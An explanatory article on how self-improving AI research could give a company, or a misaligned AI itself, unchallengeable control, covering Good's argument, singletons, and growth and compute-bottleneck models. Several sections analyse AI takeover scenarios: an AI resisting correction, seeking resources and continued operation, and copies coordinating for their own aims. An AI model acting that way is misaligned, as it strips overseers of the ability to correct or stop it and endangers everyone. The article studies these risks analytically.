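# Recursive dominance: how a self-improving AI could gain control of the systems and resources people rely on

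## What the claim says and where it came from

Recursive dominance is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) which helps to build better AI could carry its owners, or the AI system itself, to a position that nobody else can challenge. It is a chain of four claims:

1. AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up again.
2. Whoever gets this process going first opens a lead in capability over everyone else.
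3. The leader turns that lead into computing power, money, infrastructure and influence over decisions.
4. Past some point, nobody can reverse the leader's position.

Any of these steps could happen without the next one. AI might speed up research at every company at once, so that no company pulls ahead. A company might pull well ahead, grow very rich and still have to obey the courts. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of possible routes to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask for a separate argument at every step because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole route.

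"Recursive dominance" is not a standard term. Researchers use several others, most of which cover only part of the chain from self-improvement to control. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the phrase very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and gains that quickly fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the dramatic case, in which AI speeds up progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and researchers disagree about how fast it would be.

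*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published views into three groups. One of these, the "dominance doctrine", is the closest thing to a name for the whole chain. In this doctrine, the first actor to automate AI research gains a widening lead, uses it to develop weapons that can cheaply neutralise every rival's defences, and then maintains an unassailable world order.

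### Training, copies, agents and compute

The AI systems at issue are mostly large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers after each error to make its predictions slightly better. Later rounds of training reward the network for giving helpful answers or completing tasks correctly. The finished network is called a model. Developers don't write its abilities or aims line by line, which is one reason its aims can differ from the ones they intended.

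Training a leading model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. The model is a file, and its owner can load it onto thousands of machines and give each copy a different job. If the model matches a brilliant engineer, the owner needs only more chips to add the equivalent of another, instead of having to find and hire one.

On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when other software puts it in a loop. The model receives a task and writes out an action, such as a search or a piece of code. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action, until the task is done. Agents can therefore work through long jobs and operate other programs.

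Compute means both the hardware, mostly specialised chips in data centres, and the calculations it performs. Developers need it to train and run AI models. Ord uses the equation L = C × A, where L is the amount of AI labour available for research, C is the compute devoted to that research and A is how efficiently the AI uses the compute. If a research team of AI agents finds a way to run the same model on half as many chips, the team can double in size without buying more. AI research uses compute, and a leader would also want to use its gains to acquire more of it.

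### Good's argument

Alan Turing raised this worry in 1951, when he wrote that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good described a possible mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined researchers starting with a machine that had only a small lizard's capacity to learn, then spending many times as much on one that matched a human baby, and then, for a little more money, reaching a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected science to progress far faster at that stage than it ever had, and he guessed the date would be 1978.

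The version usually cited is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, explains why the process repeats. Since people designed the first such machine, anything better at design than people can design something better than that machine, and the same reasoning then applies to the successor. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to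 tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation omits that condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that each machine is better than the one before, not by how much, and the improvements could continue forever while their total stays below a modest limit. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence makes possible a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However many generations follow, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than they were at the start. An explosion also requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most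 crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to resist it. Good took something like it for granted. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* begins from Good's paragraph and treats the growth rates as an open problem.

Good's argument also doesn't depend on how long each round of machines designing machines takes, whether a weekend or twenty years. Ord calls this interval the generation time. Writers who expect the rounds to come quickly usually add a separate argument about hardware, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that six months, and the entire infinite series fits inside four years, though the laws of physics would stop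 it before speed became infinite. This argument is about how fast designers work, whereas Good's is about how capable they are, and Chalmers points out that either explosion could happen without the other.

The largest omission concerns power. People worry about abilities other than designing AI, and Chalmers's list of them includes creating weapons and taking over the world. Those abilities will explode only to the extent that they rise along with the ability to design AI, and whether they do has to be examined for each one. A system might become superb at designing its successors and remain mediocre at winning over a parliament. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post, reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a similar objection to later writing on the subject: he denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. So even if Good's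 argument succeeds completely, it supports only the claim that AI research can feed on itself. The claims about the lead over rivals, the conversion into resources and the irreversibility need separate support.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Good touched briefly on power in the 1962 essay. He thought there should eventually be only one of these machines, controlled by the United Nations. He also imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting and deciding to connect themselves together, opening "a possible route to world government". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized this idea.

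Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom meant the concept to be much wider than world government in the ordinary sense. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing else could thwart its plans. It might enforce only a few background conditions and stay nearly invisible in daily life.

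Bostrom did not consider singletons inherently bad. One could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states may be unable to solve. But he worried that if a singleton went wrong, there would be no alternative to it. When a state goes wrong today, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. He also thought a breakthrough in AI could produce a singleton, because an agency with a decisive lead could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. If its surveillance and other security technology were good enough to suppress internal challenges, the singleton might last forever.

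His book *Superintelligence* (2014) called that kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), summarising the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 7*, describes it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The advantage depends on the gap between one project and the rest, so a very capable AI does not confer it if a rival has one nearly as good.

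Bostrom asked separately whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. The early Cold War illustrates the difference. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2026), an essay on the history of the idea, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them for a period between the late 1940s and the mid-1950s. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war, but the proposal never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of dead, and Soviet bombers and missiles eventually ended the opportunity. It is far from certain that the United States could have dominated the world by force in those years, but if it did have a decisive advantage, it chose not to use it and then lost it. So a leader's position presumably becomes irreversible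 only if somebody uses the advantage, or at least threatens to.

Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to be readier to do so than a human group. People hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains his reasoning, and an artificial system need not share that caution. (Other writers build willingness into the definition of "decisive" itself, which makes for a stricter test than Bostrom's.)

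### An AI that rules, and people who rule through AI

Bostrom's definitions don't specify who or what holds the power, so the claim about recursive dominance has two versions. In the first, a company, a state or a small group rules through AI systems that do what it wants, and eventually no one can challenge it. In the second, an AI system pursues its own goals, and everyone loses control, including the people who built it.

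Amadori and colleagues found roughly this division among the experts they surveyed. People who hold the dominance doctrine believe that the operators of a superintelligent AI will be able to keep it under control. People who hold what the survey calls the extinction doctrine largely agree with them about how fast and how far AI will develop, but expect humanity to lose control of it. (A third camp, under the heading of the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much human work without giving anyone overwhelming military power or causing a catastrophe like extinction.)

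Unlike human rule through AI, an AI takeover requires misalignment, meaning that the AI's aims differ from those its developers intended. Suppose an AI has sped up its own improvement, outrun every competitor and come to run a large part of the economy, but still faithfully does what its developers want. The developers hold the power, because the AI will stop if they tell it to. The AI itself becomes the dominant party only if its aims diverge from theirs in a way that leads it to resist correction. Good recognised this in the earliest version of his argument, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

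Misalignment in this sense does not require hatred or consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action could help a system complete its task even when none of them is a final goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals because a system would seek them as means to something else. Whether a particular AI would seek them depends on the system and the constraints around it, and Sienicki and Sienicki add that not every capable AI must pursue power.

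The two versions can also combine. A small group that relied on AI to seize power would have to give it access to networks, secrets and perhaps weapons. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, it would already have much of what it needed to take over.

An AI takeover also requires a single actor to carry it out. Grace observes that all the copies of one AI might together be worth far more than the combined efforts of the rest of humanity, yet the AI could still lack a decisive strategic advantage because different owners might direct the copies to different purposes. The copies would have to act together, for aims of their own. Misalignment could also hinder self-improvement. Good had noticed by 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one that would replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

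## How AI research done by AI could feed on itself

Good's argument did not specify how much each generation of machines improves on the last or how long each generation takes. Researchers have since tried to estimate both, mostly with equations that economists developed to study ordinary invention. Applied to AI, the equations describe a company whose research staff are AI systems produced by its own research.

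### Once round the loop

AI agents at a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI, might become able to do everything its human researchers do, from proposing ideas and writing code to running experiments, reading the results and choosing what to try next. No company has reached that point, though AI already writes most of the code at the leading ones.

Suppose an AI company runs many copies of its best model to develop the next one. The copies look for improvements in software, which in this debate means nearly everything except the chips: the design of the network, the training method, the data and the programs that turn a model into an agent. When they find some, the company runs the improved model on the same machines, which gives it more copies, or more capable ones, to work on the next improvement.

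A frontier developer now employs thousands of researchers, but automating AI research could give it the equivalent of millions from the first day. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number from tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5·10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the paper counts that many tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10^13 by 5·10^5 gives 20 million researchers. The paper allows for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

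That figure assumes that an expert-level model would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that the company would give all of this capacity to research, including whatever now serves its customers. It also counts days of work rather than discoveries, and 20 million researchers would discover much less if many of them had the same ideas.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, distinguishes efficiency improvements, which let a new AI system do roughly what an old one did with less compute, from capability improvements, which let it do something better or for the first time. Developers can often trade one for the other. If training becomes cheaper, a company can build the same model for less money or a better model for the same money. When AI systems do the research, the feedback loop can therefore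 produce more AI researchers, better ones, or some of each.

Engineers have long designed new computer chips with tools that run on earlier chips. This feedback isn't regarded as an explosion, as engineers still did much of the work themselves and better tools sped up only part of it. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to differ because AI would take over a growing share of the tasks, so each improvement would speed up more of the work. Once AI does all of the research, efficiency gains at today's pace would be enough to multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. By comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

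### Why software comes before chips

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on, through two slower feedback loops that involve chips. In one, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. AI already helps with chip design, but a factory has to make the chips and somebody has to install them in a data centre before they can run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues note that such manufacturing and construction cycles usually last years.

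In the other loop, AI improves chip production itself, either by developing better manufacturing processes or by controlling robots that build and run the factories. This loop is slower still. Ord estimates that it would take decades if the improvement were, for example, a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light to print very fine circuits on chips. He estimates months for a loop based on a better way of training models, and seconds for one based on rewriting the programs around a model.

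A software improvement also applies to every chip the company already owns, whereas a new chip design helps only as new chips arrive. The growth rates of the last decade fit this. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that better hardware multiplied the compute a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year, that spending on hardware grew about 2.5 times a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, and rounded down, these gains multiplied AI developers' effective compute by ten each year. Algorithms contributed the largest factor, at a time when people did nearly all the research.

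For these reasons, most of the debate concerns what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed and all progress comes from better software. This assumption is deliberately strict, since the leading companies would in reality keep buying chips. Any progress that would speed up with a fixed stock would also speed up as companies bought more.

The distinction between improving hardware and improving software matters for dominance as well as for speed. To improve its chips with AI, a company would need factories, suppliers and building permits, and many outsiders would notice. It could run the software loop inside data centres it already has. Chan and colleagues warn that developers use their newest systems internally first, and could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing.

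### When each improvement speeds up the next

A bigger workforce pushes progress forward, but improvements also get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. Whether the loop accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Chan and colleagues express this in one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is lower, some effort is wasted because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage rate of improvement for a team of fixed size halves every time the software doubles in quality.

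So far this could describe any industry. The feedback comes in when AI does all the research. With the stock of chips fixed, Ord's equation L = C × A makes research labour proportional to the efficiency of the software, or E = kA in the present symbols, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves per month or year:

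(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on the right is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and the loop gradually fades. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort, r, as λ/β, so the condition for acceleration is r > 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which passes 1 at exactly the same point.)

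In the worked example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each time software quality doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, or about 2.64. But new ideas get harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β, or about 2.01. Progress is then 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a figure based on a recent estimate of how fast software alone improves the efficiency of training. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at the original pace takes about five weeks.

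Now suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0. Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by only 1.62, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cuts it in half. Each doubling therefore takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and nine of them take about 107 months, nearly nine years.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long | about 2 weeks | about 17 months |
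| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | the same | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | about 2 years | about 107 months |

All three companies start with the same software, chips and pace. Researchers have no obvious way to tell the cases apart early on, because the second doubling takes 3.4 months in the first row and 5.5 months in the last, and noise in real measurements could easily hide that difference.

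The value of r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down, though people tend to discuss it as if it settled the matter. How quickly the pace changes depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both numbers in the first row, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r at 1.39, but progress then takes about 32 months to become ten times as fast, because each doubling now takes 87 per cent as long as the last.

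The 17-month figure also comes from a simplified calculation. It starts at today's pace, so it omits any jump when millions of automated researchers first start work, which would shorten the time. It also omits limits from compute, data and training time, which would lengthen it. And r cannot stay above 1 forever, since software eventually runs into computational and physical limits.

Higher "quality" also need not mean greater intelligence. Nine doublings multiply A by 512, which in the simplest reading means 512 times as many researchers of the same ability on the same chips. Ord therefore says that this type of model describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because the researchers could also spend some of their time making themselves more intelligent. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to gains in capability by assuming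 that these gains raise the effective number of researchers in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could fail if one excellent researcher has ideas that a thousand mediocre ones would never have.

### Where the estimates of r come from

No fully automated AI company exists, so researchers can't measure its r and instead infer it from the years when people did the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual method, which compares how fast algorithms improved with how fast the research effort behind them grew. If algorithms doubled in quality twice while the number of researchers doubled once, r is 2. The reasoning is that the extra researchers more than made up for the problems getting harder, so an AI workforce that grew in step with the algorithms would too.

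The values in the worked example are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill studied three subfields of AI research, measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each, and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. These estimates support acceleration but are far from establishing it, because the 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes a loop that fades.

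Growing compute is probably the most serious source of error. Companies were rapidly buying chips during the years the data covers, and more compute makes possible some discoveries that researchers could not otherwise have made or used. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves performance a lot in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. An estimate that leaves this out overstates how much of the progress came from research alone. In a software-only loop, the stock of chips stays the same, so r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

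The value of λ in the example is a further reason for suspicion. Ord notes that the growth theory behind these equations takes λ to be at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate effort and need coordinating. An average of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers made progress 2.6 times as fast. AI researchers may really make each other more productive, but we would also expect a value this high if they had been getting more compute all along. The second case above, with λ at 0.7, is within the range the theory allows.

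Other errors could bias the estimates in either direction. A count of published authors misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful, and includes some authors who contributed nothing. The estimates are based on training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently a model runs, and nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for the two. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for agents, and including them would probably raise r.

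Forethought used a wider set of evidence and reached a similar conclusion, that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts r above 1. It collected estimates of how long efficiency takes to double: about 15 months for image recognition, about 8 months for training language models (with an interval from 5 to 14), and about 3.6 months for running them, though the last figure also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settled on 6 months for both training and running. It also cites a study of algorithms across computer science, in which nearly half of the families showed practically no improvement on large problems over several decades. AI algorithms have improved faster than that, but their record doesn't guarantee that the pace will continue if developers move to a very different kind of system.

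### Why the growth would not become infinite

If the 17-month example continues, the doublings keep getting shorter, and the infinitely many that follow the ninth all fit into less than two more months. In the equation, software quality therefore becomes infinite about 19 months after the start. Chalmers's speed explosion ended the same way. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, since most assume that the equation would stop describing the world before then. But he also shows that infinite growth is much harder to get than the equation suggests, even in theory.

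The equation treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately contributing to the next. In a real loop, agents have to find an improvement, build it into a system and get the system running before it can contribute, so the generation time is never zero. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. In the continuous version of this rule, capability becomes infinite within a finite time. If each round takes a month, capability passes 3 million after five months but is still finite after five hundred, because each round adds a finite amount.

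Infinite growth in a finite time therefore requires infinitely many rounds in that time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the rounds' total length to stay finite. Rounds that halve in length each time, like Chalmers's, meet this condition. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so infinitely many of them can't fit into a finite time. When the rounds do shrink fast enough, even a small, fixed gain from each one is enough for infinite growth.

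Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are extremely short, but they improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that repeatedly rewrites the programs around a fixed model will probably use up the available gains and stall. His argument also makes the worked example somewhat harder to accept, because its ninth doubling takes two weeks, while large training runs can take three months or more. For the example to hold, either the improvements must no longer require a new training run by then, or each run must deliver several doublings at once.

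He finds it plausible that progress would begin at a steady exponential rate set by human researchers, then speed up as AI takes over and each round of research gets shorter. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth would settle into a new, much faster exponential, then flatten as capability nears some limit. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect friction to turn explosive growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity, though nobody knows at what level it would flatten.

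Progress could still be fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, developers would get through a decade of progress every year. Ord's result makes an explosion harder to recognise. Growth could rise from 10 per cent one month to 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and continue that pattern indefinitely without reaching a singularity, even though it would look like the approach to one. He suggests that governments require frontier developers to report their generation times, which they don't currently have to do.

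### Speeding up once or speeding up repeatedly

Suppose a company gives its researchers an AI assistant that makes them 50 per cent more productive. Progress speeds up, but the pace will not rise again unless that progress improves the assistant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as the case in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities, even if nobody adds human researchers, chips for training or any other outside input.

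They chose a new term because "recursive self-improvement" had become too vague to test. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, reports that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to its own development, others only for growth faster than exponential, and others only for a fully autonomous process. "Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress within months. By Ord's argument, the first kind of explosion is close to impossible, but the second could happen without it.

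Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, and the paper criticises Good for assuming that it does. But a fading loop can still produce a large speed-up. In the earlier case, with λ at 0.7 and β at 1.0, if automation suddenly gave the company ten times its previous research labour, the pace would jump fivefold, and each doubling would then take 1.23 times as long as the last. Software would be more than 200 times as good by the time the pace fell back to its starting level. That improvement would take about 16 months, compared with 35 at the old pace. While the speed-up lasted, a rival would find it hard to distinguish from an explosion.

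Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how strong the loop would have to be. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models that Anthropic released in succession. Gaining a point takes roughly 15 per cent better algorithms. Their rough figure for the return to research effort is exactly 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year, so algorithms that are 15 per cent better require 15 per cent more research effort just to keep up the pace. A new model has to supply that much extra effort for every point it gains. If it supplies more, progress accelerates. (They count compute as well as people among the inputs, so their figure and Ho and Whitfill's are not quite measures of the same thing.)

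The best available estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9 per cent for each point on the index. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. The index rose 16 points between a model from early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, and Opus 4.8, and a 9 per cent gain compounded over 16 points is roughly a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration over that period.

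This is an average over 16 points, however, and the gain may have been uneven. If the whole benefit had come in the last eight points, the gain would have been 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has the data to tell whether this happened. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

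Acceleration may also be temporary. The paper calls this a growth spurt and gives two ways it could end. First, AI may speed up only part of the work. If training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and stays there until someone improves the other. Second, a particular improvement may soon reach its limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

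The acceleration might also be narrow, because the loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, a task where a computer can often check the result at once, but not AI that is good at running a factory or negotiating a treaty. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but say it could broaden if, for example, the narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn new tasks from very little data.

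### Loops that feed each other

The software loop is easier to study with the chips held fixed, but in practice all the loops would run at the same time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field raises the productivity of others. In this model, a group of loops can accelerate even when each would fade alone.

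Suppose, as a made-up example, that a 1 per cent improvement in AI software raises the speed of further software gains by 0.6 per cent, and that the same holds for chips. Neither field's growth would accelerate by itself, because its growth rate rises only if a 1 per cent improvement raises the speed of further gains by more than 1 per cent. Now suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in each field also raises the speed of gains in the other by 0.5 per cent, as better software helps to design chips and better chips run more AI researchers. When both improve by 1 per cent, the speed of each rises by 1.1 per cent, and the pair accelerates. For a larger network, Davidson and colleagues list how strongly every field affects every other in a grid of numbers, or matrix. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which is 1.1 in the example, measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth accelerates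 if it exceeds 1.

AI progress can also feed on itself through money. Better AI raises economic output, and some of that output pays for more research and chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can work within a single company that spends the revenue from its improving models on compute, even if the whole economy doesn't grow. They think this is plainly happening already.

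In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. Given Ord's result, six years is best read as a date by which the equations would have stopped working, but it is still striking that so little automation in other sectors was enough. Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks AI cannot yet do would not prevent the explosion if automation spreads to them fast enough. An r below 1 for software would therefore not by itself rule out an acceleration, but the software loop would also need more chips and money, and the whole process would then presumably move closer to the pace of chip production.

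## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

The equations for the software loop include little besides researchers. A real company also needs chips to run experiments, data to train on, people to do whatever AI can't, and months for each large training run. Any of these could limit what millions of automated researchers achieve. A limit stops the acceleration if, beyond some point, more AI labour no longer makes research faster. If more labour still makes research faster, but by a smaller amount or after a longer wait, the limit only delays the acceleration.

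### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models with and without a change and comparing the results. A faster team can write the code and fix the errors in hours instead of days, but it still has to wait for time on the chips (O'Shei, 2026, *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*). Experiments already take most of the research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute for the final training runs that produce released models.

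How much limited compute would slow the feedback loop depends on whether research labour can substitute for it. Good researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and try ideas on small models first. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large, expensive test, additional researchers will have to wait for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

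They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, and both count equally at the start, research effort F is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and AI then multiplies the labour by a thousand while the stock of chips stays the same:

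| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times as much | none |
| 0.89 | about 16 times as much | about 325 times as much |
| 0.5 | just under twice as much | twice as much |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Abundant labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is above 1, but if σ is below 1, they are complements and the supply of compute limits research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that in the second case growth could explode only if ideas got easier to find as software improved (a negative β in the growth equation). They find this fairly implausible because, if it were true, a human research staff of constant size would be enough for an explosion.

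To estimate σ, they looked at how the companies responded to prices. A company trying to keep its costs down will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how well one input replaces the other. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their first specification treats compute itself as the input and gives a σ of 2.58. The second instead uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model. This gives an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

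Both specifications use the same history, in which the share of spending on wages fell and the share on compute rose. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to a researcher. Since companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on compute, they must have been using it to replace other things, so compute and labour look like substitutes. But the models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a larger share on experiments despite the rising price, apparently because they couldn't do without them, so experiments and labour look like complements.

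The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, one to three at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In the second specification, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, about one standard error below the threshold. The table shows that this would enormously reduce the benefit of the extra labour, but research could still accelerate greatly before reaching the ceiling.

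An exchange in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* involves the same ambiguity. One participant doubted that compute would be a serious bottleneck because research compute had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, without either input becoming useless. Another replied that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown that much. If nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet, the extra compute would probably have stopped helping.

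### Small experiments and large models

If researchers could learn what they needed from a model a thousandth the size of a leading one, the compute for one frontier experiment would be enough for a thousand small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this raises the limit on research but doesn't remove it. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller experiments. More efficient training doesn't remove the limit by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the next frontier model in the same proportion.

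Researchers can already make some predictions of this kind. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs, predict how a model's errors will fall as its developer adds compute and data. Chan and colleagues cite these laws as evidence that extrapolation from very small scales is possible. But predicting how one method improves with size is presumably easier than predicting which of two methods will work better at a size nobody has tried. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Gundlach and others that algorithms for the main training run improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. If many of the best ideas help mainly in large models, researchers will miss them in small experiments.

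In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping altogether once there is too little compute to use them. They also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same record. Developers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they were buying more chips every year. With a fixed number of chips, they would have had a reason to look for different algorithms.

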